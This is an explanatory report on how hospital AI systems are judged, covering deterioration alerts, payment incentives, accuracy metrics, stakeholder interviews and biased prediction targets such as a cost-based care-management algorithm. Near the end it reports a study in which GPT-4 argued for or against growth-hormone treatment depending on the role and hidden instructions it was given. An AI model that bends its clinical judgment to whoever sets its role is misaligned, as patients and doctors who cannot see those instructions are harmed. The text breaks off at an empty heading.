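# Whose definition of success counts when a hospital AI system serves many stakeholders

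## Hospital AI systems, the people they serve and how they are monitored

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients will fall seriously ill, plan the use of beds and operating rooms, prepare bills and write clinical notes. Each of these systems affects administrators, clinicians, patients and payers (the private insurers, government programmes and employers' plans that pay for patients' care). These groups and the vendors who sell the software are the system's stakeholders. They often want different things from it, and the hospital has to decide, openly or by default, what the system is for and which measurements will show that it works. Most of the evidence on how hospitals do this comes from the United States, where the way care is paid for strongly influences what each group wants.

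Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has run one such system since May 2025. It covers adults on intermediate and stepdown units, which sit between an ordinary ward and intensive care. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), the software pulls new data from each patient's electronic record every 20 minutes, and a machine-learning model estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate within the next 12 hours. If the risk is above a preset threshold, the software pages the charge nurse of a response team, then sends nothing more about that patient for six hours. By mid-April 2026 it had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays.

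For patients, an alert may bring treatment hours earlier, which matters a great deal because only about 22% of people whose hearts stop in hospital live to go home. A false alarm may wake and frighten them. Nurses get a warning but also more work. An automated score that Duke had tried before failed to reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to the intensive care unit (ICU), and it left nurses with alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop heeding alerts after too many false ones. Administrators also have a financial interest. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* lists shorter stays, fewer ICU transfers and substantial savings among the benefits of catching decline early. Whether the payer shares in those savings depends on its contract with the hospital. If the hospital buys its alert system instead of building one, the vendor has an interest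 in defending the product.

### The main kinds of system

Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a summit that the medical journal JAMA convened, survey the range. The kinds that matter most inside a hospital are these:

- Risk prediction models score patients for a future event, such as deterioration, readmission or sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection).
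- Scheduling tools allocate beds, staff, operating rooms and appointments.
- Billing tools suggest the codes that determine what a payer owes, or draft requests for an insurer's approval.
- AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the clinical note, sometimes with billing codes attached.
- Language models answer patients' messages, summarize records or advise clinicians on diagnosis and treatment.

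Risk prediction is well established. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used some form of predictive AI, most often to predict how inpatients' health would change (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Tools classed as administrative can also affect care. Angus and colleagues give the example of software that schedules operating rooms, which could change both staffing costs and how soon a patient gets urgent surgery, yet no rule requires anyone to check for either effect. Insurers have adopted AI to evaluate the approval requests that hospitals' AI now writes.

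### How the money moves

Under fee for service, a payer pays separately for each visit, test or procedure. More services bring more income, and a note that documents a more complex visit can justify a higher fee.

Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals one amount per discharge. *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)*, by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explains that this amount reflects the average resources used for similar patients nationally, regardless of what the individual patient cost. Physicians bill separately for the same stay under a fee schedule. A doctor and a hospital treating the same patient can therefore have opposite incentives, because another day on the ward may give the doctor another visit to bill but mostly adds to the hospital's costs.

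Medicare assigns each hospital stay to one of 772 payment groups, each with a weight that reflects how much its stays are expected to cost. The payment is a base rate multiplied by the weight, with adjustments for local wages and other factors. *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, since revised), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives base rates for fiscal year 2026 of $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital. New rates took effect on 1 October 2026. At the 2026 rates, before adjustments, a hospital would receive $7,277 for a stay in a hypothetical group with a weight of 1.0 and about $10,900 for a stay in one with a weight of 1.5. Medicare splits most conditions into severity levels according to whether the patient has a recorded complication or accompanying illness, so a single line in the record can determine which group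 a stay falls into.

A longer stay therefore usually loses the hospital money, and a more detailed note can increase its payment. But Medicare covers 80% of the costs above a high threshold for extraordinarily expensive stays, and it pays less when a hospital transfers certain patients unusually early. It also cuts operating payments by up to 3% for excess readmissions and cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the most preventable harms, such as falls and catheter infections. If the deterioration alert averts a complication, the hospital saves ICU days but may lose the higher payment that the complication would have brought. Which effect is larger varies from stay to stay.

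Medicare Advantage adds another party, the private insurers that cover people who choose it. Medicare pays the insurer a monthly sum for each member, with more for members whose recorded diagnoses indicate worse health. The insurer then pays hospitals and doctors under its own contracts, so it gains when members use less care. An avoided admission saves it money under almost any contract, and a shorter stay does so if it pays by the day. Extra diagnoses in a fuller note can raise both what Medicare pays the insurer and what the insurer owes the hospital. Coding intensity, the usual term for how severe or complex care appears in billing codes, can rise without any change in the patients.

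### Objectives, targets and metrics

An objective is what an organization has decided a system is for, stated precisely enough to check whether the system meets it. "Fewer deaths on the wards" is an objective, but "better care" is too vague to check. DIHI lists fewer rapid response calls (which summon an emergency team), fewer ICU transfers, shorter ICU stays and fewer deaths in hospital as objectives for the Duke alert.

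Developers train a model to predict a recorded outcome, such as next year's cost or a diagnosis of sepsis, rather than the objective itself. This outcome is called the prediction target. The Epic Deterioration Index, which the records company Epic supplies to hundreds of hospitals, has a composite target: a rapid response call, an ICU transfer, a cardiac arrest or a death. Unlike cardiac arrest and death, calls and transfers are decisions made by staff. They serve as a proxy for dangerous illness, meaning a measurable substitute for something harder to measure. A model trained on this target therefore predicts partly who will get sick and partly whose care clinicians tend to escalate.

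The alert threshold is the predicted risk above which the system prompts someone to act. Stanford Hospital set its threshold at 65 on the index's scale of 0 to 100, after a local validation study of how well different cutoffs performed. At Duke Regional Hospital, a sister site, DIHI plans to consider how many pages the nurses can answer. Both methods are sensible, but they may produce different thresholds.

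After deployment, a hospital repeatedly measures quantities called monitoring metrics to judge whether to keep, change or retire the system. The Stanford alert shows how the choice of metric can affect that judgment. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients whose highest score just reached it. The two groups should be much alike, except that a score of 65 sent an alert to the nurse and physician and asked them to confer. At the threshold, the alert and conference together were associated with a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in escalations, meaning rapid response calls, ICU transfers or cardiac arrests. The uncertainty was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the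 comparison included patients more than nine points from the threshold. For deaths, the estimate was a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, with a range from 6.4 fewer to 5.6 more. A hospital that tracked escalations would therefore count the system a success, while one that tracked deaths could not tell whether it helped.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, pooled randomized trials of such systems and found no clear effect of predictive alerts on deaths or ICU transfers. The odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a plausible range of 0.61 to 2.31, so the alerts could have substantially lowered or raised the odds. They also warn against treating ICU transfers as simply bad, because fewer transfers may mean that staff prevented a decline, while more may mean that they caught it sooner.

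A metric shift is a change over time in which metrics a system is judged by, how people define them, or how much each one counts. For example, a hospital might judge its alert by deaths at first and by ICU days saved two years later, or it might adopt a new rule about what counts as a useful alert. Data drift is a change in patients, practice or records that makes a model's inputs differ from those it learned from, as when a new clinic brings in older patients. The two can look identical on a dashboard because either can make the same line go up or down. Data drift may call for retraining the model, whereas a metric shift calls for asking who changed the measure and why.

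### Counting hits and false alarms

Real counts make three common accuracy measures easier to follow. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) applied six scores to 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. They defined deterioration as death on a ward or direct transfer from a ward to the ICU. The following counts are for the Epic index at a threshold of 54.

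| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 54 | 8,967 | 29,029 | 37,996 |
| Score stayed below 54 | 7,726 | 317,204 | 324,930 |
| Total | 16,693 | 346,233 | 362,926 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the score flags, here 8,967 of 16,693 (54%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who do deteriorate, here 8,967 of 37,996 (24%). Patients who are about to deteriorate depend on the score's sensitivity. PPV affects the nurse who answers the pages, since roughly three in four flags here would be false alarms.

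Lowering the threshold to 41 raises sensitivity to 82% and drops PPV to 11%. This catches 4,718 more deteriorating patients and adds 78,757 false alarms, nearly 17 for each additional patient caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms one is willing to accept to avoid one missed case, which no statistic can determine.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) involves no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. In the Yale data the Epic index reached 0.808. NEWS, a score that a nurse can work out without a computer, reached 0.829, and eCART, a commercial machine-learning model, reached 0.895. (Edelson and colleagues' affiliations include AgileMD, the company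 that sells eCART.)

A respectable AUROC can go with a poor PPV, because AUROC ignores how rare the event is. Written out, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who deteriorate:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

At Yale the prevalence was 4.6%, and 8.4% of the patients who never deteriorated reached a score of 54, which gives the PPV of 24% above. If prevalence doubled while the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same, PPV would rise to about 39%, so the same software would look much better on a ward with sicker patients. *AI Monitoring*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a committee that ran into this problem with a model for predicting readmission in heart failure patients. The model's AUC met the usual standard, but the committee found that fewer than half of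 its high-risk flags were correct.

The alert's PPV depends on how it is calculated. The table counts each stay once and includes deterioration at any later point in the stay, which gives a PPV of 24%. When Edelson and colleagues instead counted individual scores and looked for deterioration within 24 hours, the PPV at the same threshold was 14.5%. Someone reporting on this alert could accurately cite either figure. Detecting deterioration also doesn't guarantee time to act. The median warning time at a threshold of 54 was one hour, counting missed cases as zero.

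### Where a definition of success enters

Stakeholders start with their own ideas of what a system should achieve, and different people may make each of the decisions that follow. Developers choose a prediction target or, for a language model, decide what its answers should favour. Someone sets the alert threshold, and someone chooses the monitoring metrics and may later replace them. If objectives conflict, the hospital has to decide how to combine them, and after deployment it can revise them or leave them unchanged. For example, Epic chose the prediction target for its index, Stanford chose the threshold of 65, and at Duke the nurses who receive the pages helped lengthen the pause after each page from four hours to six.

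Different motives can lead a hospital to the same metric, so the choice alone does not show who made it or whether power explains it. A hospital that tracks ICU transfers rather than deaths may be protecting its budget, or it may have noticed that transfers are more common and so reveal a change sooner. Gallo and colleagues gave a clinical reason for making escalations their main outcome: they believed these events were meaningful and the most preventable with an early warning. Telling these motives apart takes evidence about who proposed a metric, what the alternatives were, and whether the choice changed when the financial incentives changed.

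## What administrators, clinicians, patients and payers each call success

Several research groups have asked people what they want from hospital AI systems, mostly by interviewing those who build, run or use them. These studies rarely included patients and did not recruit payers as a group, so much more is known about what administrators and clinicians say they want.

### Twelve interviews at Duke

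The most direct comparison is with another Duke system, which identifies peripheral arterial disease (PAD), a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs and can end in amputation. About 10 million Americans have PAD, and primary care doctors often miss it. *Development and Integration of Machine Learning Algorithm to Identify Peripheral Arterial Disease* (Wang, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with all 12 people directly involved in introducing the system, conducted during its first four weeks. They were five technical staff, five operational staff and two clinicians (a vascular surgeon and a primary care doctor). The operational staff worked for the office that runs Duke's care programmes and its value-based contracts, which reward a health system for controlling costs and improving quality. This group was not purely administrative, as it included a nurse and a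 pharmacist.

The software flagged more than 1,000 patients each week. Staff selected about 30, and a team led by the vascular surgeon discussed about 20 of them in an hour-long video meeting. If the team agreed on a recommendation, such as a statin or help to stop smoking, it wrote to the patient's primary care doctor, who decided whether to act. Wang and colleagues asked each of the 12 to describe their vision of success.

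| Group | What they hoped for |
|---|---|
| Clinical (2 people) | Fewer preventable harms from PAD; a model that performs well and reproducibly; use in other health systems; doctors who know more about PAD |
| Operational (5 people) | Lower health care costs; better clinical outcomes; finding patients whom the programme can still help; primary care doctors who trust the team and consider its advice |
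| Technical (5 people) | Little downtime; a more efficient process; data that clinicians can use; monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs |

The lists overlap, and the technical staff also said they wanted better long-term outcomes for patients. But someone checking these criteria would need records of amputations for one group, spending for another and server logs for a third. The software could run for a year without a fault while primary care doctors ignored every message. Duke would have been slow to notice, because at launch it had no automatic way to track whether doctors followed the advice, and staff planned to check patients' charts by hand every six months.

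Wang and colleagues left out patients, payers and regulators because many of those affected had not yet experienced the system's effects. That reason is less convincing for payers, whose contracts already influenced who could benefit. Duke limited the pilot to patients on certain plans because only some insurance agreements covered care management or a pharmacist's help. The operational staff's wish to lower costs is probably the study's closest equivalent to a payer's view, since value-based contracts give the health system some of a payer's reasons to save money.

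### What the groups agree on

Hospital staff in one survey put benefits to patients first. *Perspective Toward Machine Learning Implementation in Pediatric Medicine* (Alexander, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2022) reports responses from 275 of the 613 physicians, health system leaders and data scientists surveyed at children's hospitals in Toronto and Palo Alto, California. Respondents ranked five possible reasons for putting a model into use. The most common first or second choice, at 74.5%, was that the predictions would lead to different actions that could improve outcomes. Next came a problem that causes substantial illness or death (64.4%) and a problem that is common (36.7%). Only 14.5% ranked reducing physicians' workload that high, and 4.7% saving money. The Canadian and US hospitals did not differ significantly on any of the five reasons.

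Rahimzadeh (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, found similar views among people connected with the Texas Medical Center, a complex of more than 60 institutions in Houston. In three focus groups held by video call in May and June 2025, 19 participants, including clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates, agreed that patient care should come before everything else.

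That agreement doesn't settle much, because two systems can both help patients in different ways and with different trade-offs. A narrower but more useful point of agreement is that a prediction has to change what someone does. One of the Duke clinicians had no interest in learning about a risk that is "either otherwise obvious or not actionable." A physician in Houston described colleagues who had learned which buttons to click to get past their sepsis alerts. A hospital can reject a model on these grounds no matter how accurate it is. Even the technical staff at Duke put accuracy second, and one of them would gladly accept 80% of the best model's accuracy in return for a clinical team willing to use the model and give feedback.

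### Different outcomes

In Europe, people's hopes for AI seem to depend partly on who starts the project. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 55 people, including clinicians, managers, lawyers, IT staff and vendors, held in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland between November 2023 and April 2024. When clinicians started a project, they tended to stress medical quality, patient safety and workload. Efficiency, use of resources and economic sustainability were more prominent when managers led.

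Many interviewees saw clinical and economic value as connected, and time savings seem to offer both. One researcher said that a pitch to a hospital's commercial director should show how much time a tool saves, how that time could improve care, and how many more patients the hospital could treat. But if clinicians hoped to use a saved hour for longer conversations with patients and the director hoped to use the same hour for more appointments, one side will be disappointed even if the tool works as promised.

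A harder case is a Stanford model that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that staff can offer them advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Cagliero, Char and colleagues interviewed 17 people about it. The review *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* says they looked for "values collisions," where designers, clinicians, administrators and patients disagreed. In one, according to Char's slides on the project, *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations*, patients and designers disagreed about what should happen when the prediction is right but the conversation would be inappropriate. Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting* (2023) describes a programme with a similar purpose, which aims to increase the number of these conversations. If a hospital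 measures success by that number alone, a conversation that the patient did not want counts as much as one that helped.

Developers can be unsure which outcomes matter even before they consult anyone else. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and clinicians in the United States in late 2025 about "agentic" AI, a loosely defined term for systems meant to plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. A professor of medicine who is also a chief data scientist said that "we don't know what are the metrics that matter." The head of one startup dealt with this by having a small group of physicians test each planned change before release, so in practice those few physicians decide what counts as good enough.

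### The same outcome, weighted differently

Stakeholders in Houston disagreed most sharply about whether clinicians should tell patients that AI had contributed to their care. Patient advocates and ethicists mostly thought they should, especially if they used it for a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a message to the patient. Physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding to their administrative work. One physician expected to spend most of each visit explaining AI tools. Both sides wanted informed patients and enough time for care, but they disagreed about how much of one to give up for the other. Texas law now requires clinicians to disclose AI that they use for diagnosis, which settles part of the question there.

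People in different departments may also disagree about whether the same error rate is acceptable. The professor whom Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed thought that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient primary care, where a doctor can correct a mistake at a follow-up visit, but would be unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. A physician in Houston thought that before using a risk score, clinicians should decide what they will do at a given threshold and ask "how much are we willing to be wrong."

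Stakeholders also disagree about whose outcomes count most. Arbelaez Ossa, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating ethics in AI development*, interviewed 41 experts on AI in health care, most of them in Europe. One technical expert asked whether a standard should reduce errors slightly for everyone or greatly benefit a small group, and who would lose in each case. The expert also warned that a model with an AUC of 0.98 would look excellent even if it failed mainly on Black patients. An administrator who read only the overall figure would miss the problem, but a Black patient would have good reason to call the model a failure.

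### Different time horizons

The Duke system was mainly meant to prevent amputations and cardiovascular events, but that benefit could take years to show up in the data, and the pilot had to show value soon enough to keep its funding. Clinical and operational staff therefore wanted to start with the most "impactable" patients, meaning those with a primary care appointment within a week of the team's review, since a doctor who is about to see a patient is more likely to act on a message.

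The rule made sense for a pilot, but it worked against another of Duke's aims, reducing disparities in PAD care. People without regular access to primary care rarely have an appointment in the coming week. All three groups recognized that the rule might have to change once the pilot ended. If it stays, the programme could look effective on its short-term measures while doing little for some of the patients at highest risk.

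A urologist told Goerss and colleagues that research on new tools takes time away from patients, even though a good tool would later save that time. Clinicians in the European study tended to want stable software that fits their routines, while IT staff and vendors were used to frequent updates. Some participants, mainly from industry, saw promise in AI for prevention but doubted that current financing rewards it enough. A hospital under financial pressure may favour a tool that saves staff time this year over one that prevents illness later.

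### Benefits for one group, costs for another

Char's slides quote someone who was revolted when unnamed colleagues asked whether a model could identify patients with 24 hours or less to live. The idea was to place these patients under observation, which lets a hospital care for them without formally admitting them, because "if they die in Obs, they don't count as a death." The hospital's recorded mortality would fall although just as many people died, and dying patients would lose a normal inpatient bed.

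The slides do not identify the speaker or the people who asked, and we can't judge from one anecdote how common such requests are. Still, this is a clear case where a more accurate model could leave patients worse off. After the interviews, the Stanford design team prioritized explaining that they had evaluated the predictions only for identifying who needs advance care planning.

More often the drawback is extra work. Alexander and colleagues cite a warning by Wears and Berg that administrators often choose a clinical computer system and receive its benefits, while clinicians bear the burden of making it work. The Duke team tried to avoid this by writing to primary care doctors before a visit instead of interrupting them with pop-up alerts. This spared the doctors some work but required a surgeon, a pharmacist and other staff to review patients every week.

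Participants in Houston feared a "vicious cycle" in which a hospital buys AI to become more efficient and then has to see more patients to cover the cost. Clinicians would have less time for each patient and for checking the AI's output, and the hospital would need still more efficiency. Rahimzadeh did not test this prediction, but it is a reason to ask what will happen to the time a tool saves before counting that time as a benefit to clinicians or patients.

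### How far to trust the answers

Interviews like these can reveal unnoticed disagreements, but they can't measure how widespread they are. Wang and colleagues spoke to everyone involved at Duke, but that meant only two clinicians at one site. Their affiliations include DIHI, which put the system into use, although neither interviewer had worked with the team before. One of the Houston focus groups had three participants. In the European study, the formal analysis covered only the 16 people interviewed in Rostock, Germany, and partners elsewhere compared the results with their own notes. The contrast between projects led by clinicians and those led by managers therefore comes largely from one site.

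Recruitment can also distort the picture of what a profession wants. A company director told Goerss and colleagues that when you invite physicians to discuss AI, you often get the head physician or a researcher, who has time to come, but you also need the people who would use the tool every day in the emergency room. In the paediatric survey, 87% of respondents were physicians, and Alexander and colleagues suspect that people interested in machine learning were more likely to reply.

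A larger problem is that people may not act on the priorities they state. Physicians at a children's hospital are unlikely to tell a researcher that money matters more than children's health. The ranking also doesn't show how strongly they feel, since someone who puts money last may still refuse to run a programme at a loss. Duke is a rare case where stated priorities can be compared with actions. Staff there wanted equitable care, but they chose patients partly by insurance plan and upcoming appointments. This doesn't make them insincere, because they had more than 1,000 flagged patients a week, time to discuss about 20, and a pilot to keep going. Decisions made under such limits are better evidence of what an organization will give up than survey answers are.

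How researchers ask a question can also affect the answer. *Machine learning for precision medicine* describes an exercise in which developers imagined themselves as patients while designing a hypothetical tool. They talked mostly about the people the tool would affect, and raised patients' preferences, cost and access. An interviewer who asks the same developers only about engineering may hear much less about these topics.

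Patients are often not consulted. *The algorithm journey map* documents a large health system where staff adopted a sepsis tool without involving patients at any step, and nobody interviewed suggested that they should have. Researchers can ask patients about a specific model, however. For *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, researchers told patients, caregivers and neurosurgeons how accurate one model was at predicting survival with an aggressive brain cancer, then interviewed them about such predictions.

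Surveys reach more patients but may ask a narrower question. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (Shao, Scheideman and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 82% of 418 people with diabetes would use a wearable device with AI if their clinician recommended it. That result measures willingness to try a product but doesn't show what would make patients glad they had tried it. The paper's own list of priorities distinguishes patients by personal safety, clinicians by clinical workflow and administrators by productivity. The list is expert opinion, and its five groups don't include payers. For payers, the best available evidence is what their contracts reward and how they use their own algorithms.

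## Choosing what the model predicts or is told to favour

When developers choose a prediction target, they adopt a definition of success before the hospital has anything to monitor. Their choice also affects later monitoring, because accuracy normally means accuracy at predicting that target. If the target is a poor proxy for what patients need, a model can pass its accuracy checks and still steer care to the wrong people. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to decide who should get extra help.

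### Cost as a proxy for need

Many health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

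Predicting benefit directly is hard because it requires estimating how each patient would fare with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the algorithm's developers used next year's total medical spending as a proxy for need. This choice was defensible because sicker people usually cost more to treat, insurance claims record spending in detail, and one aim of the programmes is to save money.

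In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed the effects of this choice in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, as well as health records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

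The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A hospital that compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong.

But Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

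This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as sick. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point instead to barriers such as transport and child care, to distrust of the health system, and to how doctors perceive and treat Black patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but any accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the gap.

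### What a different target changed

The study's best-known estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation, not a new model. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation shows how large the gap was, but it uses data on how sick patients turned out to be, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

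The researchers trained three models of their own on the same data, each with a different prediction target, to see what a usable model could do. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
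| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The group also accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, so someone looking for next year's largest bills would prefer the cost model. But the two models captured almost the same share of avoidable costs, which are the costs that care management can plausibly reduce. Care management programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care.

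Even for a payer that cared only about savings, predicting avoidable cost would have worked better than predicting total cost, and it would also have included more Black patients. Convention may explain the original choice better than a conflict of interest does. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar tools.

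Doctors could have corrected the ranking when they decided whom to enrol, but they changed it very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

### The vendor's response and what followed

After their study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They continued to work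 together without pay, aiming to include the improvement in a future version.

The paper didn't name the company behind the algorithm, but on 25 October 2019 New York's financial services and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm, which its Optum business had developed. They asked the company to either prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The letter called the algorithm's results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not," according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

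There seems to be no public record of how the inquiry ended or whether the revised model reached hospitals. The 84% figure is good evidence that a better target was available in 2019, but it doesn't show that any patient got fairer care.

The study gave other developers a way to test for bias by checking whether Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same score. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) applied this test to its own risk models. In *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events*, Goetschius, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested for bias by race and sex in a model for Medicare patients. The model's target resembles the avoidable costs in the table above.

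The University of California, Davis, health system built a care management model that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* compared predicted with actual visits by race, gender and neighbourhood. This comparison can reveal prediction errors, but the cost algorithm passed the same kind of check. If one group goes to hospital less often than equally sick people in another group, a model can predict visits perfectly and still underestimate that group's needs.

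### A discharge model in Chicago

A model can also favour the wrong patients even when its target is easy to measure and its predictions are right. In UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, the physician and ethics professor Marshall Chin describes a project at the University of Chicago's hospital to shorten patients' stays. The data team planned to predict who was likely to leave soon and assign those patients a case manager, who would clear remaining obstacles to discharge. The team began work in late 2017 with three years of patient data, according to an article excerpted by The Living Library.

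The team started with clinical data, then found that adding patients' postal codes made the predictions more accurate. People from poor or mostly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay in hospital longer, so the more accurate model would have sent case managers mainly to white, affluent and well-educated patients, although others probably needed the help more.

The plan made some sense for a hospital that wanted to free beds and cut costs, since a little help may get a nearly ready patient home a day earlier. But a case manager could make a much larger difference for a patient who is well enough to leave and has no help at home.

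Chin says the data team was horrified when it saw what would have happened. The team then worked with the hospital's diversity and equity committee on formal checks for later algorithms. Dropping the postal code alone might not have been enough, because clinical records can contain some of the same information about poverty. Chin suggests adjusting the thresholds so that different groups receive equal resources. The model could instead predict which patients will be medically ready to leave but face delays, which is closer to what a case manager can fix. Chin's account gives no figures, so the size of the disparity is unclear.

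### How business constraints shape the target

Neither case reveals much about the discussions where developers chose a target. Passi and Barocas (2019) observed such discussions directly for *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, though in car lending rather than health care. One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large US company they call DataVector. A subsidiary sold car dealers "leads," the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

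The staff first defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their decisions, so there was too little data to predict them. The staff then turned to credit scores, which the company had for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges. Business analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the staff set out to predict who scored above 500.

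Many people fell between 476 and 525, a range that straddled the cutoff, and the models could sort them only slightly better than chance. Free outside data didn't help. The data scientist couldn't tell whether commercial data would help without buying it, and the company decided not to buy it. The company halted the project two months later.

Predicting dealers' decisions would have sent each borrower to the dealer most likely to lend, but would also have repeated any bias in those decisions. With the cutoff, borrowers whom the model placed below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even if some dealers would have financed them. Passi and Barocas don't think either target is clearly fairer. They found that the staff never explicitly debated which was fairer, and that business needs, available data and cost influenced the choice much more than ethical views did.

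One abandoned project in another industry can't establish how health care vendors work, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects. The project does suggest a plausible reason why care management systems predict cost, since insurers already had the claims data. The evidence about how much power shaped the target is mixed. The paying customers' interests determined what "quality" meant from the start, and borrowers had no say. After that, missing data changed the target more than any stakeholder's wishes did.

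### The growth-hormone letters

Users can give a language model a new objective with every request. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been around the 10th percentile. In a stimulation test his growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre, below the usual US cutoff of 10 but above the cutoff of 7 in many other countries. He has no known condition that would explain his height, and his bones are not slow to mature. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections for perhaps a couple of centimetres of extra height, so reasonable people could disagree whether it is worthwhile.

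Yu and colleagues presented the case to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in three separate sessions. As a paediatric endocrinologist, it wrote to the boy's insurer and urged treatment as soon as possible. As the insurer's representative, it wrote a letter refusing to pay. As the boy's parents, it gently told him that he didn't need the hormone. Both letters cited his bone age, the doctor's as a sign that time was running out and the insurer's as a sign that he was growing normally.

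Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) presents this as a change in the model's clinical and moral judgment, but Yu and colleagues had told the "endocrinologist" to request approval and the "parents" to discourage their son. Only the insurer's instructions left the answer open. The example therefore mostly shows that GPT-4 readily argues for a position it is given, although the insurer's letter suggests that a role alone may be enough to sway it.

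This is still a serious concern because a hospital or insurer can put such instructions where doctors and patients never see them. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor and one of Yu's co-authors, said in 2025 that a 3% fall in authorization rates across the health system could redirect billions of dollars.

### Where a language model's default priorities come from

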